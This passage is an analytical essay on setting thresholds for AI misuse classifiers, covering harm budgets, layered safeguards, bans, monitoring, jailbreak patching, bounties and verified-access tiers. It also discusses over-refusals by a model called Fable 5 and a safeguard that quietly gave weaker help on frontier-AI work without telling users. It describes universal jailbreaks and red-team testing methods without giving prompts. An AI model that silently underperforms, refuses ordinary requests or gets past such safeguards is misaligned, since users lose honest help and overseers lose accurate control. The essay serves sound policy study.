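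A target miss rate would show how strict a classifier is meant to be more clearly than any of these rules. Anthropic's posts on Fable 5's safeguards don't give one, and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind requirements described above are in words, not rates. The clearest numerical target in Anthropic's research, the 0.1% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues used, is for harmless requests refused rather than harmful ones missed. A developer may have good reasons to keep a target miss rate private. Publishing it would give attackers some idea of how many attempts to plan for, and the developer might be unable to prove that it had met the target.

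Anthropic does state a different kind of goal, which is to make any remaining universal jailbreak take so much time and effort to find that the company can detect and stop attackers before they use it at scale. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours of visible attempts to find one. The classifier is strict enough if Anthropic notices and shuts the attacker out within 10 hours, but too loose if that takes 60. Under this goal, the right threshold depends on how quickly Anthropic can catch attackers as well as on how much harm a miss would cause.

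## What can limit the damage from the misses that remain?

A harm budget B limits the miss rate to B / (N · q · H), where N is the number of dangerous attempts, q is the chance that a miss leads to harm, and H is the loss if it does. A developer can improve the classifier to meet this limit, or raise the limit by lowering N, q or H. In the invented biological weapon case (case B), where the limit is 0.1%, cutting the attempts from 100 a year to 10 would raise it to 1%.

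| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Stops some of the requests that the classifier misses |
| Bans and identity checks | Fewer attempts (N) |
| Monitoring across many requests | A lower chance that a miss leads to harm (q), if the developer notices the project in time |
| Bounties and fast patching | A shorter life for each bypass, so fewer attempts can use it |

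### When two layers multiply

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of dangerous requests and the model's own refusals also miss 10%. The two layers together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they fail on the same requests. In general, the joint miss rate is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the requests the first let through. If the second layer misses half of those requests, the pair misses 5%.

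There is little evidence on whether real safety layers tend to miss the same prompts. In Anthropic's 2025 test with machine-written jailbreaks, the model alone answered 86% of the prompts, and adding classifiers reduced that to 4.4%. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of the prompts that the model would have answered. Checking whether the failures are related also requires the classifiers' miss rate on the prompts that the model refused, which can't be calculated from these two figures.

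Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of what the other misses. But the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and such a jailbreak gets past every layer that could have blocked the answer. Layers probably fail fairly independently on ordinary requests but together under skilled attack, because an attacker discards every prompt that any layer stops.

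A layer can also be missing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic had written in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that a failure of its output classifiers would be somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation, and that it expected such failures to be rare. Contractors are less likely than strangers to want a weapon, so the gap may have done no harm, but with the classifiers off, the miss rates measured in testing did not apply to those exchanges.

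### Bans and monitoring

Bans limit how many tries each account gets, so their effect depends on how hard it is to open a new one. An attacker who needs only an email address to sign up can replace dozens of banned accounts with some effort, but doing so is close to prohibitive if each account requires a different person's passport.

The developer shouldn't ban people too readily, because most blocks are false. For example, a biologist who has 20 exchanges a day, 4.5% of which a classifier wrongly blocks, has about a 47% chance of reaching five blocks within five days. A ban therefore needs better evidence than the number of blocks, such as a human review of what the person asked.

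Monitoring can supply some of that evidence. Suppose one user in 100,000 is working on a weapon, and such a user is three times as likely as anyone else to ask a given borderline question. Asking one such question raises the chance that a user is working on a weapon to about 3 in 100,000, which is far too low to act on. Asking ten raises it to about 37%, because each question triples the odds and 3^10 is about 59,000. The real figure would be lower, since a virologist who asks one of these questions has good reasons to ask the other nine.

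Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for jailbreaks. It says these can do better than the real-time ones because nobody is waiting for an answer. In September 2026, McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose use could have supported bioweapons development. The blocks show that the monitoring finds some of these users, but not what share of them.

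Monitoring works best when the developer knows who the user is. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows this argument from banks' checks against money laundering. An identity check at the start can't detect someone who drifts into misuse later, and monitoring can't establish who is responsible if accounts are anonymous. The paper therefore proposes vetting researchers and their institutions, screening the model's answers, and analysing behaviour over time.

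### How quickly a bypass can be closed

Anthropic tested fast patching on about 16,000 prompts from past attacks on its classifiers. It had a language model write variations on the earlier half, retrained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days. The patch also raised the false positive rate on one set of hard biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

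At this speed, Anthropic expected in 2025 that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for weapons questions would be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. If such a jailbreak works on 10% of days and everybody uses it on those days, the average miss rate is at least 10%, which is a hundred times the harm budget's limit in case B.

Anthropic argues that an amateur needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a day's access wouldn't help anyone much. This is plausible if the amateur has to come back each time an experiment fails, but much less plausible if they can ask for a complete plan in one day and work from the saved answers. Anthropic admits it is uncertain about this and provisionally left such short projects out of its main analysis.

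A developer can start patching a bypass only after learning about it. Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks ranged from $1,500 to $26,000 in 2025. It estimated that the top bounty came to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Gleave and co-author Rich Barton-Cooper. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

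Bounty terms can also leave a jailbreak working on other companies' models. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants from disclosing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms leave it unclear whether a tester may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks has no non-disclosure agreement and lets testers warn other companies, but it pays nothing.

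### What trusted access checks and unlocks

*Trusted access* means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. It is the main remedy for dual-use requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October, and the help page Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants have to show | What it unlocks |
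|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, a description of their security work and, for organisations, basic account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a suspected flaw is real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also a record of professional testing, background checks on staff and company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
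| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review that involves the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |

The tiers apply to the Mythos models and to recent Opus and Sonnet models. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data stay forbidden in all three tiers, and the classifiers may still block some permitted work. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days and on Red Team applications within two weeks, but Red Team decisions were taking longer because of high demand.

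None of this loosens the safeguards on biology. In August, Anthropic was working with the US government to set up a separate access programme for life scientists. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives them Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the programme as the way for them to access that model's advanced capabilities.

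OpenAI has similar arrangements. At the end of April 2026 it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have a service agreement with it. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access.

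### Why the same request becomes safer

Recall the 100 people who send an identical request for help breaking into a network, of whom 99 are security staff and one is a thief. The chance that any one request is dangerous is 1%. Suppose all of them apply for verification, and the developer approves 90% of the security staff and 1% of thieves. The odds for an approved user are then

(1/99) · (0.01/0.9) ≈ 1 in 8,900

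If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is about 0.1%. At that threshold, the developer should block this request from a stranger and answer it for an approved user. The classifier is the same in both cases, but the developer knows something about the approved user that isn't in the text.

The check also gives the developer reason to be stricter than before with the people it turns away. About 10 of the 99 security staff fail it, along with nearly all the thieves, so a request from someone in this group has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, up from 1%.

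### Stolen keys, insiders and outsiders

Attackers have a reason to steal approved accounts. In 2025, Anthropic listed account theft among its threats, along with attackers who talk their way into approval, and said it watches for leaked access keys. The cyber programme now requires organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon expires. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived keys and require sign-in methods that resist phishing.

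Insiders are harder to deal with because they pass every identity check. If 1,000 organisations each had 75 approved users, and one user in 10,000 was willing to misuse the access, there would be seven or eight such people, all with looser safeguards. Background checks would remove some of them. The rest would have to be caught through monitoring, which is presumably why Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data. Organisations that were already exempt from retention don't have to, so Anthropic will have less data from them to review afterwards.

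A developer can also withhold direct access to the model and give customers only its output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which the model runs in the background and the customer receives, for example, a list of suggested patches. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. This lowers q for both insiders and thieves, but it only helps with tasks that someone has already built into a product.

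Trusted access also excludes some legitimate users. An independent researcher, however skilled, can get only the lowest cyber tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. The lower tiers are open to foreigners in principle, since Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards. But the top tier depends on a review with the US government, and when Mythos 5 came back in June, a group of US organisations got it first. *Know Your Scientist* relies on universities and institutes to vet their own staff, which would be little help to a scientist who doesn't work at one.

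### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

All these measures affect one another, so a developer writing a safety case needs a way to estimate their combined effect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's lack of dangerous capabilities from those based on the safeguards around a model that has them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a safeguards-based case for a hypothetical developer.

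The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to a weapon. Paid testers then try to get the model to answer these requests, in any order and with any wording. The developer plots the number of requests each tester gets answered against the hours that tester has spent evading the safeguards.

The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned but lets them keep their accounts, and adds hours to their score to account for the ban. To work out how many hours to add, a second group of testers tries to get around the identity checks.

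The next step turns those hours into risk. Let a be the number of people a year who make a serious attempt, D the damage from a success, p(t) the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people keep going before they stop. The yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a and D play the parts of N and H in the harm budget. The safeguards enter through p(t). If someone gets Q requests answered per day from an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) days longer, where E(r) comes from the testers' results:

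p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker needs 60 answers for a project and can get two a day from an unguarded model, which takes 30 days. Evading the safeguards adds 90 days, for a total of 120. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in 20 for 120, the safeguards cut the number who get all 60 answers by a factor of ten. The developer calculates R with the guarded model available, subtracts R without it, and releases the model only if the difference is below a set threshold.

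A developer's response time matters after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk then rises gradually, because attackers still have weeks of work to do. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month stays below it. Both periods are illustrative, but a developer can use the same comparison to work out how fast it has to patch.

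The method covers only novices with less than $30,000, not state programmes. Its inputs are mostly expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The method is also hard to use when a few answers, such as a single working exploit, are enough to do serious harm, because the damage could come before any patch. When Anthropic argued for its own safeguards in 2025, it judged that nobody could yet make confident numerical statements about this risk, and settled for showing that the safeguards put significant obstacles in an attacker's way.

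### When no threshold is good enough

Let F be the highest false-block rate a developer will accept. Once the other measures have reduced N, q and H as far as they can, the harm budget sets the highest acceptable miss rate, m*. If every threshold that keeps the miss rate at or below m* has a false-block rate above F, no threshold meets both limits.

Case B shows how this can happen. The classifier's scores for harmless and dangerous requests form two bell curves 4 standard deviations apart, and F, the limit on the share of harmless requests blocked, is 1%. The strictest threshold that stays within F misses about 4.7% of dangerous requests, but the budget allows only 0.1%, so the other layers would have to cut the expected harm by a factor of 47. Three independent measures that each cut it by a factor of four would be enough (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). If they overlap so much that together they cut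 it only by a factor of ten, the allowed miss rate m* is 1%, and meeting it means blocking about 4.7% of harmless requests, more than F allows.

The developer then has to withhold the capability from the public, either by blocking the whole subject, as Anthropic did with nearly all biology on Fable 5, or by offering the full model only to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Withholding may be temporary. Anthropic gave Mythos first to organisations that secure critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers got comparable models. Fixing those flaws reduces the harm from a later miss. If even vetted access would exceed the budget, nobody outside the company should get the capability.

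The alternative is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself. One way is to filter the training data. The Frontier Model Forum also describes *unlearning*, which tries to erase particular knowledge after training, and *distillation*, which could produce a specialised model that is good at, say, medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for a weapon. A developer would need several such models to serve different users, and it is unclear how well the gaps in their knowledge would hold. Unlike the other measures here, removal still applies if someone steals the model's weights and runs them without classifiers or account checks. But the thief could retrain the model, and according to the Forum, a small dataset may be enough to restore what unlearning removed.

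## Is it right to be stricter where failure would cost more?

The argument for matching a classifier's strictness to the cost of failure has four premises and a conclusion:

1. No classifier stops every dangerous exchange unless it also blocks nearly everything else.
2. The cost of a miss differs by orders of magnitude between uses and between models.
3. A stricter threshold lets fewer dangerous exchanges through.
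4. The extra false blocks cost less than the harm they avoid.
5. So the acceptable miss rate should fall as the blast radius grows.

Fable 5 was the clearest case of a developer being stricter where failure would do more harm. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* said in June 2026 that Fable's filters were almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's. The article described the caution as understandable, because without the filters Fable would be as good at hacking as Mythos.

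Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A developer can eliminate misses only by withdrawing the model or blocking the whole subject. The other three premises are easier to dispute.

### How much can a rare catastrophe justify?

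An epidemic is worse than a defaced website, but setting a threshold requires a damage estimate, and for a disaster that has never happened that estimate is close to a free choice. In the harm budget's hypothetical biological weapon case (case B), $10 billion of possible damage and false blocks at $1 each led to a threshold of about one in a million. Raising the damage estimate to $10 trillion lowers the threshold to one in a billion, at which even a school question about giraffes might not be safe enough to answer. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough imagined loss outweighs any improbability.

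Tests narrow the range less than one would like. In the test that most suggested Mythos 5 could replace rare experts, six teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease, and two of the three teams without one beat all three that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

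Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz read the same results in the AI newsletter instalment *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and thought the danger that the threshold was meant to flag had probably arrived. Six teams are too few to settle the disagreement. If both kinds of team were equally good with the model's help, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five, and this could easily happen even if specialists kept a modest advantage. The graders also estimated the time saved, rather than comparing these teams with teams that had no AI.

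The best reply to the objection is that the argument depends only on which kind of miss costs more. A miss costs $1 million on average in case B, against $100 in case A, the common cyberattack. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the true cost is between $1 and $10,000 in case A and between $10,000 and $100 million in case B. These ranges meet only at $10,000, so biology should still get the stricter classifier. How much stricter it should be is far less certain. If a false block costs $1, the right threshold in case B could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

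The second premise therefore supports more caution about some dangers than others, but it can't justify any particular level of strictness. A developer that cites a possible catastrophe should also say what evidence would persuade it to loosen the classifier. Otherwise, uncertainty can only justify keeping the classifier strict. Falling below Anthropic's formal threshold is evidently not enough, since Anthropic kept the broad biology restrictions for its next model after finding that it, too, fell below the threshold.

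### Whom does a stricter classifier stop?

A group with a working universal jailbreak gets its answers at almost any classifier threshold. A state may bypass the classifier entirely. Anthropic wrote in June that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

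Attackers can also use another company's model. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar argument from about 100 security leaders, who said the June suspension took a tool away from defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI offered its own model, GLM-5.2, as a replacement.

A stricter threshold can reduce misses much more than it reduces harm if it mostly stops unskilled people. As an invented example, suppose unskilled people make 90 of every 100 dangerous attempts and skilled people make the other 10. A stricter threshold cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1% for the unskilled, but only from 80% to 70% for the skilled. Misses fall by more than half, from 17 to about 8. If a skilled person is 50 times as likely to turn an answer into real damage, however, expected harm falls by only 14%.

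One argument for strictness is that a model can make some unskilled people dangerous by supplying the expertise they lack. This is the worry behind Anthropic's lower biology threshold, which concerns people with, say, an undergraduate science degree at most. If skilled people were only five times as likely as unskilled people to do damage, the same change in the classifier's threshold would cut the harm by about 27%. A strict classifier also slows skilled attackers down, and the developer may notice their blocked attempts.

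The third premise holds for help that no unguarded model provides, and it holds best when the person misusing the model needs a lot of that help. For software flaws that any model can find, a stricter threshold reduces the developer's count of misses but barely improves safety.

### The blast radius of a false block

Mozilla's Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of the Mythos class, to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in Firefox 150. The weaker Opus 4.6 had earlier helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. The counts come from different searches, so they are only a rough guide to what the stronger model added. Mythos 5.2 also roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities, according to Mozilla's Brian Grinstead, whom Pogorelec quotes.

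Mozilla had access to Mythos, so Fable's classifiers didn't limit its work. The loss is to teams that maintain other software and have only the public model. If a classifier sends them back to an older model, some flaws will stay unfixed, and an attacker may find them first.

In biology, more is at stake both in stopping misuse and in allowing legitimate work. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Suppose a strict classifier lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by one in 10,000. That saves 100 lives a year on average. If the classifier also delays one vaccine by a week each year, and that vaccine would have saved 100 people a day, 700 people die because of the delay. If it lowers the chance of the epidemic by one in 1,000 instead, it saves an average of 1,000 lives a year, more than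 the 700 lost to the delay, but nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

Defenders of strict classifiers can answer that a blocked researcher still has access to a weaker model, while an epidemic can't be undone. The first point is a good one, because a false block loses only the extra help the stronger model would have given, not the whole value of the vaccine. But the harm from a miss is also limited to what the stronger model would have added, and a more capable model increases both the loss and the harm. The second point applies to false blocks too, because the deaths of patients waiting for a vaccine are also irreversible.

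The fourth premise, then, does not hold for every subject. The conclusion follows only where the harm from a miss grows faster than the loss from a false block. That is surely true of ransomware, which defenders seldom need, and probably not true of finding and repairing flaws in one's own code. The question is open for virology, where Anthropic has been strictest.

### Was the alternative a weaker model?

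Mowshowitz thinks many complaints about Fable 5 wrongly compare it to Mythos without safeguards. Anthropic was never going to give the public that model, so the alternative to Fable was Opus. A user whom the classifiers send back to Opus 4.8 about 5% of the time would otherwise have had Opus all the time.

This holds up well for the June launch. A biologist whose question set off the classifier got an answer from the model they would have been using anyway. Delaying the release until the better classifier arrived in August would have kept the stronger model from everyone else for two months without helping biologists.

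However, the comparison covers only false blocks. Compared with having only Opus, releasing Fable also created new chances of a dangerous miss, which would harm many people who never use the model. Mowshowitz's point shows that users had little to complain about, but not that the release was safe enough for everyone else.

A developer could also use this argument to defend any restriction, because it decides what the alternative is and could choose to release nothing. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus. Within days, the same question got a normal answer. The block was better than having no Fable, but that doesn't make it reasonable.

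In the same post, Mowshowitz still urges Anthropic to cut the 5% to 1% and then 0.1%, and calls better biology classifiers "badly needed". One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, suggested Anthropic should have named the model "Claude Mythos-early-limited", so that people would be pleased to have it early.

The comparison works least well for people who compete with someone who has the full model. A company that stays on Opus while its rival moves to Mythos falls behind, even though its own tools are no worse. One of Fable 5's safeguards put other AI developers in that position.

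### Who should set the costs?

Besides its classifiers for dangerous subjects, Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against *frontier model development*, meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. At first, Fable gave less effective help with such requests without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page system card but not in the launch announcement. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

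After an outcry, Anthropic apologised within two days and made the safeguard visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8. It warned that the change would cause more false blocks for a while, because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be broader to stay robust.

Anthropic said it feared accelerating other developers who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but it wanted a safeguard that would also work on developers willing to break the terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later added a national security reason. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and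 Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

Whatever a developer's motives, its financial incentives favor the wrong level of strictness. In biology and cybersecurity, a false block annoys a paying customer, while most of the harm from a miss falls on people outside the company. A developer that considered only its own finances would make those classifiers too loose. It would make classifiers for frontier model development too strict, because a false block there may slow down a competitor. If the company gains from false blocks, their cost to it is negative, and under the expected-cost rule it would block every request in the category, however harmless.

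Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, describes what the company has to gain. AI labs spend billions on models that open-source developers, mostly Chinese, then copy and turn into a cheap commodity. Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, but doesn't accuse it of faking its concern. If so, Anthropic could be sincere and still make a biased estimate of the harms.

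In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, finds the cyber and biology filters frustrating but "intellectually consistent", and calls the hidden safeguard a market entrenchment tactic. Willison, a software developer and blogger, welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Mowshowitz suspects the motives were a mixture of competition and safety, and considers both legitimate.

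The LessWrong essay tries to state Anthropic's case fairly before rejecting it. One objection is that frontier development has no clear border with the rest of AI research. Its author asked many friends who work on AI safety, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, which made them reluctant to use Fable. The essay also warns that a few people at one company were deciding what everyone else may use AI for, while making it harder for others to catch up.

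The argument's own premises support this safeguard much less than they support the biology block. Anthropic gave no estimate of how much harm a miss would cause, and it kept using its strongest models for its own AI research, which carries the same kind of risk. The point about weaker safeguards elsewhere may still be right, but a company should not be the only judge of whether its competitors are too dangerous to help.

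Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing the restriction. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else could. A follower could still use the top model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier before the ban passed to the new leader, so Howard isn't quite right that the frontier wouldn't advance, by definition. The proposal would remove the leader's conflict of interest, but it would also speed up the developers Anthropic says it is worried about, some of whom may have weaker safeguards.

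Users also don't set the estimates of how much harm a failure would do. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter classifier, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Fable Is Back* complained that neither users nor, apparently, Anthropic had any say in what an "abundance of caution" meant. The government had pushed for the change, and the June suspension showed that officials can also misjudge severity. It seems better for regulators to check a developer's estimates, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, than for either side to decide alone. A company should also put restrictions that protect its business in its terms of service, where customers can judge them as commercial terms.

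### Other rules for choosing a threshold

A developer could ignore the cost of failure and use a simpler rule. The table shows the results of two such rules for case B, the invented biological weapon. The classifier is the same as before, with scores that form two bell curves 4 standard deviations apart. Each false block costs $10. The last two columns add the expected harm from misses to the cost of false blocks.

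| Rule | Misses | False blocks | Yearly cost with 100,000 harmless exchanges | Yearly cost with 10 million harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for every model, halfway between the curves | 2.3% | 2.3% | $2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| False blocks capped at 1% | 4.7% | 1% | $4.7 million | $5.7 million |
| Misses capped at 0.1% because of the potential harm | 0.1% | 18% | $0.3 million | $18 million |

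The strict rule does far less harm when few harmless exchanges come near the subject, and far more when many do. Setting strictness only by the size of the possible disaster is therefore a mistake for subjects that often come up in harmless exchanges.

**One standard for all models** would prevent a company from quietly tightening it against a rival or loosening it for a product launch. Lambert comes close to defending this, writing that Anthropic's safety policies would be easier to support if they all took one form. Anthropic wants rules written into law and "applied equally across frontier model developers". Neither is asking for the same threshold on weak and strong models. That would make little sense, because an answer to the same question that gets past the classifier can be useless from a weak model and dangerous from a strong one. Instead, all developers should use the same method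 to estimate the harm from classifier errors, so that two developers with equally dangerous models get similar thresholds.

**A fixed cap on false blocks** is the rule behind Cunningham and colleagues' 0.1% refusal target. Mowshowitz's figures of 1% and 0.1% are targets for better classifiers, not caps, but they reflect the same concern for users. A cap is more practical than any rule about misses because customers can count how often the system blocks them and complain if the figure is wrong. It also pushes the developer to improve the classifier. But it doesn't limit misses, even on a subject as dangerous as nerve gas. And because false blocks cluster in a few subjects, a useful cap would have to apply to each subject separately.

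**Deciding by who is asking** has some support from Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations. He told Stokel-Walker that banks and operators of other vital systems should test their own defences with the strongest AI available, and that cutting off allies abroad would also hurt American security. Anthropic's verification programmes apply a similar idea.

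This rule fits the argument from blast radius better than the others, because the same estimate of harm can justify a looser threshold for a bank's security team than for a stranger. But the developer still needs a threshold for strangers, many of whom are legitimate users without the right credentials. The rule also gives whoever runs the checks considerable power over who may do research.

**Open access** would take that power away. Lambert argues that no private company will end up in sole control of a technology this powerful, and that governments will want either to control it themselves or to have it open. Lambert considers an open ecosystem "a far safer outcome". More people could study the models, repair software with them and build on them without anyone's permission. This argument is convincing for abilities that open models already have, because anyone blocked by one company's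 classifier can use an open model instead.

Lambert's case is much less convincing for new abilities. If a strict classifier turns out to be a mistake, the developer can loosen it the next day, as Anthropic partly did with biology in August. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back or add a classifier to the copies. Lambert's case is strongest against the concentration of power, which is a real danger, but the case gives no reason to expect defences against an engineered pathogen to spread as quickly as the means to make one.
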